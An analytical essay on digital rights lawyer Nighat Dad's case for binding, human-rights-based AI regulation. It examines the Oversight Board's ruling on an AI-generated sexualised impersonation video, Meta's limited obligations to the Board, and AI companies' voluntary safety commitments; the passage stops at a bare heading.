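# Nighat Dad's case for binding, rights-based AI governance

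## Nighat Dad's work and the legal ideas behind the argument

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer and digital rights campaigner. She argues that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) under international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil people's rights. She wants governments to require AI companies to be open about their systems and accountable for the harm those systems do, rather than rely on the companies' promises.

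Dad's position grew out of work on online abuse. She founded the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani non-profit, in 2012, according to the foundation's *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), though its newer publications count from 2013. The foundation works on free speech online, privacy, data protection and online violence against women. It has challenged the government as much as technology companies. Dad campaigned against the surveillance powers in the bill that became Pakistan's 2016 cybercrime law, and the foundation's *Violation Even After Death* (2026) still describes the organisation as confronting "both state and corporate actors". This distrust of both fits human rights law, which makes the state responsible for protecting people and also limits what the state may do to them.

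In 2016 the Foundation opened a helpline for people facing abuse online. Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit (2026), in *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report*, trace it to repeated requests for help, especially from young girls, at the Foundation's internet-safety workshops. Staff help callers recover hacked accounts, ask platforms to remove abusive content, and offer legal advice and counselling. The helpline has handled 23,032 cases in all. It received 3,012 new complaints in 2025, of which 2,586 concerned cyber harassment, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline Crosses 3,000 Complaints in 2025* (2026). Women made up 58% of the people who contacted it that year.

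These figures count only people who knew of the helpline and chose to use it, so they do not measure how common online abuse is in Pakistan. They do show the kind of people Dad has had in mind for a decade, those seeking what lawyers call a remedy, which is a way to stop a violation of their rights, correct the harm or obtain compensation. A remedy is often hard to get. In 2025 the Foundation's legal team took 143 calls, assisted 68 survivors and made 30 visits to courts and the national cybercrime agency. Some of the other callers presumably did not want a lawyer, but few went to a court or an investigator accompanied by a Foundation lawyer.

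AI is a new source of the same complaints in this work. In a signed note in the helpline report, Dad describes synthetic imagery and increasingly sophisticated impersonation as new challenges for platforms and for those who support survivors. Dad also wants the helpline to explore using AI to detect threats early, and describes part of the task as learning "to make these tools work for the safety of users".

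Two appointments took Dad from Pakistani casework to international rule-making. In May 2020 Dad became one of the first 20 members of the Oversight Board. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, set up the Board and funds it to review the company's decisions about users' posts. "I truly believe in the power, influence & independence this board will have," Dad wrote at the time, as reported in Dawn's *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020). Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who also sits on the Board, told Lawfare that members judge Meta's decisions against the company's own standards and international human rights law. Dad had therefore spent three years applying law made for states to a private company before the second appointment.

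In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named Dad to a new advisory body on AI, which had 39 members, according to Dawn (2023). In a statement on joining, Dad promised to bring "a global majority world perspective" and to address "real-time threats and vulnerabilities" that marginalised communities face. "Global majority" is Dad's preferred term for the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East and their diasporas, and is used similarly to "Global South".

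Dad still holds the first two of these three posts. Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF on Safer Online Spaces and Stronger Communities* (2026), a November newsletter, names Dad as Executive Director, and Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* listed Dad in December 2026. HumanX's *Nighat Dad*, a speaker biography from a technology conference, describes Dad as a former member of the UN advisory body and as part of a group of technology leaders who advise the French government on digital governance. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body for people who settle disputes outside court, announced that its members had elected Dad a trustee in October 2023. It is unclear whether that term is still running.

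### What human rights law requires of states, and of companies

The modern human rights system starts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Two treaties then turned its contents into obligations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as free expression, privacy and fair trials, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights such as work, health and education. A state that joins takes on three kinds of duty. It must respect rights, so it may not use a biased program to decide who gets welfare or a visa. It must protect people from others, for instance by forbidding employers to use hiring software that discriminates. And it must fulfil rights by taking active steps, such as setting up a body to hear complaints.

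Companies are missing from that list because treaties are agreements between states. The UN committees that monitor the covenants examine the conduct of governments. Suppose someone uses a company's image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a woman in Lahore. She cannot take the company to a UN committee. She needs a law in Pakistan, or in the company's home country, that forbids what happened and gives her a way to seek a remedy. If no such law exists, the failure under international law is the state's, because it owed her protection.

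This complicates a common argument for the rights-based approach. Ana Beduschi, quoted in Geneva Academy's *New Models of Governance Must Address the Human Rights Challenges*, recommends human rights law for AI because it "provides a legally binding framework". The framework does bind governments, but it binds the companies that build most AI only once a government has written its obligations into national law.

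The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, address this gap. Under these principles, states must protect rights, companies should respect them, and victims should have a remedy. In *AI governance and human rights*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Jones (2023) explains that companies' responsibility to respect rights applies to their activities worldwide and includes due diligence, which means looking for the harm a product might do to people's rights before and while selling it.

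The weakness is that states "must" act but companies only "should", and governments are careful to keep to this wording. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), companies "should take meaningful responsibility" for respecting human rights, while states "must abide by their obligations under international law". The results so far are limited. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social performance, assessed 200 of the most influential digital technology companies and found none that gave evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment covering its AI. A company could have done such an assessment and kept it private, so the finding is about disclosure. But a private assessment is not much use to a person harmed by the product, which is the problem Dad's demand for transparency is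 meant to address.

### The three-part test

Most rights have limits, and much of human rights law concerns how a government may set them. Under Article 19 of the civil and political covenant, a restriction on freedom of expression must pass a three-part test. It must be set out in law, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and be necessary and proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would work and that the harm to expression is not out of scale with the benefit.

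The recent bans on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, show how the test works. Indonesia and Malaysia imposed them after a scandal over sexualised deepfakes of women and children. To meet the first part, each government would have to point to an existing legal power to block a service; an official's improvised order would fail. The second part is easy to meet, since protecting women and children from this abuse is plainly legitimate. The third is harder, because a complete ban also cuts off everyone who used Grok for something harmless. Each government would need to show that a fine, or an order to disable the image tool, would not have been enough. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by another founding member of the Oversight Board, also argues that it is not clear that bans on whole platforms pass the test. The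 writer concedes that a ban may be tempting when a company ignores court orders.

Critics object that human rights are too vague to guide AI, especially when one right conflicts with another. Jones replies that human rights law is well suited to weighing rights against each other, and that much of it sets out how to do so. Article 21 of the same covenant, for example, permits only those limits on peaceful assembly that conform with the law and are necessary for purposes such as public safety. The reply is fair up to a point. Everyone who applies the test has to answer the same questions in the same order, which most ethical codes don't achieve, but they can still reach different conclusions. The British campaign group Liberty holds that facial recognition breaches everyone's human rights and wants it banned, while Jones reads the same law as allowing the technology where there are good safety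 or security reasons and proper constraints.

The test also applies to the rules Dad wants. A law that makes AI companies remove or block content restricts expression, so it has to pass all three parts.

### Four kinds of rule

Debates about AI governance often run together four things that differ in who writes them and in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Example | If a company ignores it |
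|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | Anyone: companies, campaigners, professional bodies, governments | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Bad publicity, perhaps |
| Voluntary commitments | The company making the promise | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Bad publicity; the company can also rewrite the promise |
| Non-binding international standards | States, usually through the UN | UN Guiding Principles | Political pressure and an agreed yardstick for critics |
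| Enforceable law | Legislatures, or states by treaty | The EU's AI Act | A regulator or court can order changes or impose penalties |

Ethics principles are the loosest. Jones points out that ethics is a branch of philosophy with many competing versions, and that courts do not award remedies for breaches of it. Ethics can also crowd out the law. Jones cites a 2020 review of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, in which 23 mentioned international human rights and only five used them as a framework. But the ethics label can mislead. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, calls its 2021 text on AI a recommendation on ethics, yet its first listed value is respect for human rights and states adopted it together, so it belongs with the non-binding standards in the table.

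A voluntary commitment is more specific than a principle and can look much like a rule. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had pledged since 2023 not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. The Just Security essay reports that this pledge virtually disappeared in a revision of 25 February 2026. The company's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". That may be a reasonable business judgement, but if the pledge had been a legal requirement, the company could not have dropped it on its own.

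Some people who take human rights law seriously defend non-binding standards. Yuval Shany, a law professor, observes that existing rights to equality and privacy already govern AI systems, and recommends developing new standards through informal "soft law" processes at this stage. The argument for soft law is that states can agree on a declaration long before a treaty, and a declaration is easier to revise. Soft standards also sometimes become binding. In 2022, for example, the European Commission proposed making human rights due diligence, a central idea of the Guiding Principles, compulsory for larger companies. GCHRAGD (2025), a human rights organisation, summarises a UN working group's finding that states are increasingly moving from voluntary guidance on AI to mandatory legislation.

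Dad argues for the fourth kind, enforceable law, meaning binding rules that a court, regulator or treaty body can enforce against the party that breaks them. ComplexDiscovery's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) compares the Council of Europe's binding AI convention with the UN's Global Digital Compact, which is not binding. But the convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that join it, and those states must then impose duties on companies, which they may not be able to do. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse treats the practical capacity to enforce rules on the main developers as a condition for any regulation that serves human rights, and concludes that none of the three major regulatory regimes genuinely serves them. A country like Pakistan would find this condition hard to meet because the leading developers are all based elsewhere.

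### How much weight each source can bear

Dad does not seem to have set out the whole argument in one text. Readers have to piece it together from several kinds of documents, some of which are better evidence of Dad's views than others.

The best evidence of Dad's views is statements under Dad's own name, such as the 2023 statement on joining the UN body and the 2026 note in the helpline report. Both are short, and neither contains a call for binding rules. They are solid evidence of Dad's concern for marginalised communities and about AI-driven abuse, but much weaker evidence of support for any particular legal solution. Paraphrases are less reliable. After a HumanX panel in San Francisco in April 2026, the Foundation reported that Dad had spoken about "the growing need for protective frameworks", which could mean a statute or a set of guidelines. The conference's blurb for Dad's roundtable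 on gendered harm is weaker still, since the organisers wrote it.

Dad also signed joint texts, such as Coding Rights' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, a 2023 open letter from women and non-binary people of the global majority who work on technology policy. The signature is good evidence that Dad agreed with the letter's message, but poor evidence that Dad chose any particular phrase. Much the same is true of a report by a working group on which Dad sat, and members of such groups also bargain and may accept paragraphs they dislike in order to keep others.

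The Oversight Board's publications need the most care because they are so close to the subject. The title of the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an October open letter to the people building AI, could summarize part of Dad's case. But the letter represents the position of the Board as an institution, and Dad is one of about twenty members. The Oversight Board (2026) credited a different member, Nic Suzor, with leading the work on its July report.

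Documents from the Digital Rights Foundation are partial evidence of Dad's own views. Dad founded and runs the organisation, so its policy positions are unlikely to differ much from Dad's, but staff do much of the writing. Dad is one of three named editors of the helpline report, while the Foundation's study of AI-generated TikTok videos about a murdered child credits two research associates as its authors. The Foundation has also sent the Oversight Board a comment on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, listed alongside Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report 2025* (2026). That comment is evidence of the Foundation's policy, not of Dad's opinion as a Board member.

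## Safety as the protection of people's rights

Dad does not seem to have published a definition of AI safety, but her statements suggest that a system is unsafe when it exposes people to violations of their rights, and that safety checks should start with the least protected people. When she joined the UN advisory body in October 2023, she stressed "the potential human rights issues that may affect marginalised communities worldwide". She also told The News International that members from countries like Pakistan would stop the Global North from dominating the discussion. In Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in Cases Involving Minors Flags Urgent Child Online Safety Crisis* (2026), Dad said that when new technologies meet "already weak protection systems, it is children and women who pay the price". On this view, harm depends on what the technology can do and how much help its target can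 get.

On 7 April 2026, the HumanX conference held a roundtable centred on Dad's work, called "Whose Safety? Whose AI?". HumanX advertised it as a discussion of "what meaningful AI safety looks like outside traditional policy frameworks", in a world where a few countries hold most of the power over AI. This description is the organisers' rather than Dad's, but it fits her 2023 statement.

AI developers often use "safety" more narrowly, to mean a property of a model that they can test. They write a set of dangerous requests, count how often the model complies and compare the rate with a threshold. Suppose an image generator refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests to undress a woman in a photograph. That is a good score, but a million requests would still produce a thousand pictures. The score also doesn't reflect what happens next, which depends on where each woman lives and who is around her.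 In Pakistan, the national cybercrime agency has offices in only 15 cities, and Sarwar and colleagues report that 892 of the helpline's complaints in 2025 came from cities without one. Some of those callers faced hours of travel to pursue a complaint, and a rights-based assessment would start with them.

The two approaches sometimes agree. In January 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women to remove their clothes or put them in swimsuits or torn clothing. Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026) puts the number of women affected in the hundreds of thousands but gives no source. Ordinary testing of the image tool should have caught this. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, argues in a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) that the violation happens when the system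 makes the picture, even if nobody ever shares it.

The rights-based definition doesn't establish when a product is safe enough to release, though. Any image tool with millions of users will play a part in violating somebody's rights, so someone still has to weigh the harm against the burden of preventing it.

### The Instagram video

The most detailed example of that weighing is a case about an eight-second video posted on Instagram in September 2025. It showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. According to the Oversight Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's automated system flagged the post the next day, but no human looked at it. Two users then reported it as pornography and one of them appealed, but no human looked at the reports or the appeal. The user who appealed told the Board that the video was AI-made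 and impersonated a friend. According to this user, the friend had closed her account, but the poster had kept making sexualised content from her image.

Meta's specialists reviewed the video only after the Board raised it. They decided it broke no rules but restricted it to adults. According to the Oversight Board's February 2026 notice inviting public comments, *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation*, Meta reasoned that the restriction respected expression while keeping unsuitable material from younger users.

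Meta also has a rule against non-consensual intimate imagery, which applies when three conditions are met. The image must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person must be nude or nearly nude, or in a sexual act or pose. There must also be some sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a police or media report, or a complaint from the person shown. Meta accepted that the woman's clothing counted as near nudity under this rule. But it told the Oversight Board that it had no indication she was "a real person", and that it would have removed the video if she had complained herself. She had left Instagram, so the outcome depended on whether she came back to report the video.

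Nobody seems to have confirmed that the video was AI-made. The poster did not say whether it was, Meta was not yet checking videos at scale for the metadata that could show this, and the Board relied on the friend's account. No one has publicly identified the tool either, so better testing of models would not help this woman now. Her protection depended on how Meta handled the reports.

### Why the Foundation makes consent the test

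Digital Rights Foundation sent the Board its comment on 26 February 2026, the last day for submissions. It is a collective text with no named author. Under Meta's nudity rule, moderators ask how much of a body is visible. The Foundation argues that they should instead ask whether the woman consented, because the harm lies in the missing consent and the damage to her reputation, and both can occur when she is fully dressed.

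The helpline's records support this. Sarwar and colleagues count 361 complaints about image-based abuse in 2025, compared with 150 about non-consensual intimate imagery. Image-based abuse often involves ordinary photographs with a suggestive caption, emojis or music added. A moderator looking for nudity would approve most of these. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* adds that fabricating a person's likeness without permission violates her autonomy, whether or not the content is sexual.

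Age limits fail for a related reason, which is that they are designed to protect viewers rather than the woman in the pictures. The people most able to hurt her, such as relatives, neighbours and employers, are mostly adults, and they can copy an adults-only post and upload it elsewhere. Teenagers can get round weak age checks, while stricter checks raise privacy problems. Digital Rights Foundation cites a caller's account of an actor whose brother knew that pictures of her were fake, and said he would kill her if anyone else saw them. This is one second-hand report, but it shows how age limits and labels can fail. An age limit would not have hidden the pictures from other adults, and the brother would have learned nothing new from an "AI-generated" label.

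The rest of the Foundation's Pakistani evidence covers both public figures and private women. Someone made a lewd deepfake of Azma Bokhari, Punjab's information minister, in 2024. Others circulated fake images of actors kissing and put vulgar slogans on pictures of women at the annual Women's Day march. The helpline began receiving complaints about AI-made images only after people had used them heavily against women politicians and journalists around the 2024 elections. Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* also reports this surge, using the helpline's figures for that year.

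The Foundation wrote in its comment that its helpline had handled cases of Pakistani women living in Italy or the UK who died in so-called honour killings, but it did not say that AI images led to those deaths. The Oversight Board's summary of the comment describes the women as targets of abuse in a passage on AI-generated images, which makes the link sound firmer than it is. The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) includes a better-documented example from Pakistan's Kohistan region, where a father and uncle reportedly shot an 18-year-old woman dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. The Board does not describe the photograph as sexual or say whether AI was involved.

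Like the helpline's overall figures, this evidence does not show how common the abuse is. Sarwar and colleagues recorded 32 complaints about generative AI or deepfakes in 2025, about 1% of the total, 30 from women and two from men. That was fewer than in 2024, though they caution that the fall need not mean less harm. A woman cannot report a picture circulating in a group she has never seen. Three-quarters of callers found the helpline through social media, but only 45% of women in Pakistan used mobile internet in 2024, and the helpline received eight complaints from the remote region of Gilgit-Baltistan in 2025. Staff may also have filed some complaints about AI-made pictures under blackmail or fake profiles.

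Dad's April 2026 statement draws more from its figures than they support. According to the Digital Rights Foundation release, she told reporters that nearly one in four women globally already experience AI-enabled abuse. The helpline report gives a similar figure, but it apparently comes from a UN Women study of women in public life, who are unlikely to be typical. Dad also cited a 28% rise in cases involving minors, from 124 to 159, but that count covers complaints of every kind. The argument from severity does not need these figures, because if one picture can get a woman killed, a platform has reason to act quickly even if such pictures are rare.

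### What the Board accepted

The Board overturned Meta's decision in June 2026 and required the company to remove the video. A five-member panel prepares each decision and a majority of the full Board approves it, but the Board does not publish individual votes. Dad was presumably a member when the Board considered the comment from her own organisation, but no public record seems to show whether she took part, so the decision can't be attributed to her.

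The Foundation got much of what it wanted on principle and less on procedure.

| Digital Rights Foundation asked Meta to | Oversight Board decision |
|---|---|
| Treat sexualised AI impersonation as non-consensual sexual content | Agreed; ordered removal under the rule on non-consensual intimate imagery |
| Ban suggestive as well as explicit depictions | Kept the existing rule, which covers near nudity and suggestive poses; urged attention to local context |
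| Presume non-consent for private individuals when there are credible signs of impersonation or AI manipulation | Called such impersonation "non-consensual by default"; recommended adding it to the signs of missing consent |
| Stop treating age limits as an adequate response | Agreed |
| Provide rapid human review, stop closing reports automatically and suspend distribution during review | Criticised the unreviewed reports; made no new recommendation on these measures |
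| Use image matching to block re-uploads | Made no recommendation |
| Create a dedicated way to report this abuse | Agreed; recommended a separate category in standard forms worldwide |
| Give trusted civil society groups a priority channel | Recommended letting users choose friends or relatives to report for them |

The gap on review times matters in practice. Sarwar and colleagues report that Instagram took an average of 6.1 days to respond to Digital Rights Foundation in 2025, even though the foundation has a direct channel to Meta for urgent cases. The median was three days, so a few very slow cases pulled the average up. Ordinary users have less access to Meta. When the Oversight Board decided the case, Meta's specialised form for reporting intimate imagery, which has an option for deepfakes, was open only to residents of Texas and Florida. The Board lists the case under Colombia, Mexico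 and Peru.

The Board received 13 comments, several with similar requests, and had made consent central two years earlier, so we can't conclude that the Foundation persuaded it. Its July 2024 decision concerned AI-made nude images of two famous women. A user reported the image of the Indian woman on Instagram, but Meta's system closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and then closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case. Meta automatically removed the image of the American woman because it had already added an identical one to a database that blocks known images.

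Meta told the Oversight Board that it had relied on media reports when it added the American image, and that it had no such reports about the Indian one. Meta had the same rules and technology in both cases, but it protected one woman better because journalists had noticed her. A private woman in Lahore would normally have no press coverage. Dad's definition of safety is meant to identify this kind of unequal protection.

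In 2024, the Board asked Meta to treat any sign that sexual content was AI-made as a sign that consent was missing. Its 2026 request covers only AI impersonation of real people. The Board still prefers the broader 2024 version, which Meta had not meaningfully adopted.

### Removal, presumed non-consent and lawful speech

The Oversight Board judges Meta's restrictions by the three-part test. Removing the Instagram video easily meets the legitimate-aim requirement, because the rule protects women's privacy, health and equality. On necessity, the Board considered age limits and labels as milder measures and rejected both, convincingly in this case, because the harm comes from people seeing and sharing the video. A temporary hold on distribution would also be milder than removal, and Digital Rights Foundation's *Inside Pakistan's Digital Abuse Crisis* (2026) renews the call for limits on spread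 during review. But if nobody can show that the woman consented, a hold would have to end in removal anyway.

Clarity is the weaker point, because people must be able to tell in advance what a rule forbids, and Meta's specialists had concluded that this video broke none of its rules. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims get such images taken down, told the Oversight Board in 2024 that it had never heard of Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The Board has now asked Meta twice to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual".

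Presuming non-consent is harder to justify than removing one video, because it changes the outcome when nobody knows whether the person consented. In 2024 the Board considered applying this presumption to all intimate imagery, real or AI-made. It decided that doing so would remove too much lawful content and that Meta's automated tools could not yet apply the presumption. The Foundation's proposal is narrower, because it covers private individuals and requires "credible signals" of impersonation or AI manipulation. The proposal would need a list of those signals to be clear enough, and the Foundation does not supply one.

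Whether the presumption of non-consent is proportionate depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. A woman can appeal if Meta wrongly removes a picture she made of herself, and get it back, but she cannot make her family forget a fake that Meta wrongly leaves up. This difference favours the presumption, provided that appeals work. In both of the Board's cases, however, no human read the appeals people made to Meta. Having to prove consent can also harm people. For example, a sex worker who uses an AI-made likeness to hide her identity might have to reveal it to Meta.

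Meta rejects even the Oversight Board's milder version. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), its response as updated in September, Meta objects that people sometimes share AI images of themselves willingly, and that removing these would be disproportionate when an age limit would be enough. It also considers the proposed signal unworkable within the structure of its rule. Neither Meta nor the Board estimates how many lawful posts would be removed. The Board did try to limit such removals by proposing that Meta could conclude a sexual image impersonates nobody if the user says openly that it is AI-made and nothing connects it to a real person.

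India's Internet Freedom Foundation supported stronger rules but asked for safeguards for satire, journalism and political speech, according to CADE's *Internet Freedom Foundation urges Meta Oversight Board to strengthen rules*. In its comment to the Oversight Board, WITNESS argues that the proposed ban does not cover satire unless it sexualises an identifiable person, and that calling something art does not replace consent. Digital Rights Foundation likewise puts a woman's control of her likeness above artistic expression when someone uses AI to sexualise her, and warns that malicious users can easily claim to be artists.

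This answers the objection for the Instagram video, which targeted a private woman and had no apparent political or artistic point. It works less well for politicians. Satirists have long used sex to mock the powerful, and the Foundation's proposed ban covers suggestive AI depictions of all "real individuals", even though its presumption covers only private ones. The ban would therefore include an AI cartoon of a prime minister in bed with a lobbyist. WITNESS limits its own presumption to realistic images, which would exclude the cartoon. The Foundation could adopt that limit without weakening protection for the women who call its helpline about realistic fakes.

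## Why Dad wants binding law and not company promises

Meta removed the Instagram video because it has agreed to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. It has never agreed to follow the Board's advice, so it could reject what the Board advised on AI impersonation. Meta chose both arrangements, and the woman in the video had no part in either.

One argument for binding rules is that a company can reinterpret or withdraw its own promises, and people harmed outside its main markets have little leverage over it. A right is not protected if there is no remedy for violating it, so someone other than the company must be able to enforce the company's duties.

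Dad's own words support only some of these steps. The rest come from Paris Peace Forum's *Beyond the North-South Fork on the Road to AI Governance* (2022). The Forum, a French initiative on global governance, helped convene the 21 experts whose discussions informed the report. Dad was one of them, but she does not seem to have sat on the committee that wrote it. When the report came out, she said in Paris Peace Forum's *AI Governance* (2022) that the Global South was "already behind the Global North" in developing rules to "guide and filter" the use of AI.

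| Step in the argument | Dad's own words | The 2022 working-group report |
|---|---|---|
| A company can reinterpret or withdraw its promise | No known statement | Ethical principles become rhetoric when nobody can enforce them |
| People outside the main markets have little leverage | The Global South is "already behind" on regulation (2022) | Platform owners act with impunity, particularly in the Global South |
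| A right without a remedy is not protected | Children and women "pay the price" where protection is weak (2026) | People harmed by AI urgently need "workable remedies" |
| Someone other than the company must enforce the duty | No known statement | States should agree conventions and other binding processes |

Dad's 2022 remark is about missing laws, so it supports the step about leverage only indirectly. Mohan, Jahin and Mahmood (2025) make the complaint about companies in their title, *How Zuckerberg Reminded Everyone That Meta Doesn’t Care about the Global Majority*.

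### The 2022 report

The working group counted more than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles, most of them from rich countries. It argued that without enforceable standards, human rights values in such documents "too often end up being deployed as mere rhetorical devices". The group took this claim from earlier research and did not test it, but it had a good example in the Christchurch Call, a 2019 pledge on online content. The group considered the Call perhaps the nearest thing to a global consensus on moderation, but the Call puts no legal duty on any company.

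The group made four recommendations. Governments should lead a dialogue, open to companies and civil society, to agree on regulatory principles. There should be a global database of AI laws so that countries can learn from each other's mistakes. Countries in the Global South should require foreign companies to assess the social impact of an AI service before offering it, and may need to make them show their source code to the authorities. These countries should also give young AI researchers reasons to stay, partly by getting global technology companies to invest in local laboratories. The compulsory assessments are the clearest example of a binding rule on companies. The Paris Peace Forum report separately calls for treaties, through bodies such as the UN, against abuses of AI that harm citizens.

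Much of the report is about money. Developing countries supply data and raw materials for AI and then buy the finished services from abroad. According to UN figures the group cites, American and Chinese firms had received over 94% of funding for AI start-ups in the previous five years. The group wanted a "fair value distribution" between the Global South and the AI powers, but it did not say how to calculate the shares or who would collect them. That proposal goes well beyond anything Dad has said in the statements quoted here.

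The group admitted in a footnote that rights-based regimes have limits in countries with weak institutions and may not deal well with structural and collective harms. These limits affect its own proposal, because a regulator without engineers cannot do much with a company's source code, and a compulsory assessment achieves little more than a voluntary one if nobody competent reads it.

### What Meta must do and what it may ignore

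The Oversight Board is an unusually serious attempt to hold a company to its promises, so it is a fair test of whether companies can take them back. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require Meta to carry out a ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether it has the capacity to act on them. The board's policy recommendations aren't binding, and Meta only has to reply to them publicly within 60 days.

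Some of the safeguards are strong. Meta cannot take back money it has put into the Board's trust. The Oversight Board (2023) charter can be changed only if Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees agree. The trustees may not remove a Board member because of a ruling. But Meta appoints the trustees and decides the size of any future contributions.

The Board's reach is also narrow. It can order Meta to restore or remove posts, but not to change an AI model. WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's direct messages are outside its remit, although a fake picture can do its worst damage in a family chat. Anyone who asks for a review must have an active Facebook or Instagram account. The woman in the Instagram video had reportedly closed hers, so she probably could not have brought the case herself.

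*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Meta's own account, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. At that rate, roughly 80 would remain undone. The percentage is generous because it includes any recommendation for which Meta agreed to "at least some changes", according to the news article *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. It also gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change in what Meta allows. Meta adopted labels for AI-made content at the Board's urging, but it has not published the data the Board requested on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement.

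The percentage also leaves out decisions on which Meta never asked for the Board's advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped scanning proactively for what it called less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and without saying what human rights checks it had done, if any, according to BusinessWorld's article of the same title. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Board speaking for himself, said it looked like "buckling to political pressure", according to Fortune (2025). A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, researchers and fact-checkers urged the members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight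 Board to resign in protest*. Dad remained on the Board. The charter did not oblige Meta to consult the Board first, so Meta could reverse years of policy without breaking its promise.

Meta can also back out more slowly, by cutting the Oversight Board's funding. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had already cut the funding and might end it after 2028. In May, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives the amount as $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026). If the new money is all the Board has for 2028, its budget that year will be less than half the yearly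 amount promised in 2024.

As far as the record shows, Meta has kept its narrow promise to obey rulings. The evidence supports a more modest version of the first step in the argument, which is that companies can keep a promise and still control how much it covers and how long it lasts.

### AI companies' promises

AI developers have mostly promised less than Meta did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input where appropriate from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and none of the companies is based in Pakistan.

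EA Crux Project's *Voluntary Industry Commitments*, an online reference page, lists no penalty for breaking such commitments and finds that no company has fully complied. It also warns that competition may lead companies to abandon them. In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, which closely fits that warning.

Since then, two companies have given outside evaluators access. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), announced agreements with METR,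 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside assessment is a real improvement on companies assessing themselves. When an assessor can publish bad findings, it is much harder for a company to back away from its promises quietly. But a bank examiner has legal authority, and the bank cannot turn her away. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and it can publish findings but cannot order fixes. These assessors study models and company practices and do not hear complaints, so a woman whose face appears in a fake picture gets no remedy from them.

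Outside assessors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety committees in October 2026, a week after the company dismissed them from its safety staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that abrupt dismissals for conduct that had recently been normal would frighten colleagues and weaken "third-party accountability". Their account is disputed, and OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors came later, but a contract with an assessor can do little about employees who have decided to keep quiet.

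Calls for stronger oversight have become common. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed a letter in September 2026 asking for it at the leading AI companies. By November, Pielemeier (2026) had compared four open letters on AI governance in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. The Oversight Board's October letter insisted that overseers must be independent of the companies they oversee, according to Sina Finance (2026). Meta funds the Board through a trust, so the letter either concedes that the Board falls short of this standard or implies that the trust makes it independent enough.

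### The case for self-regulation

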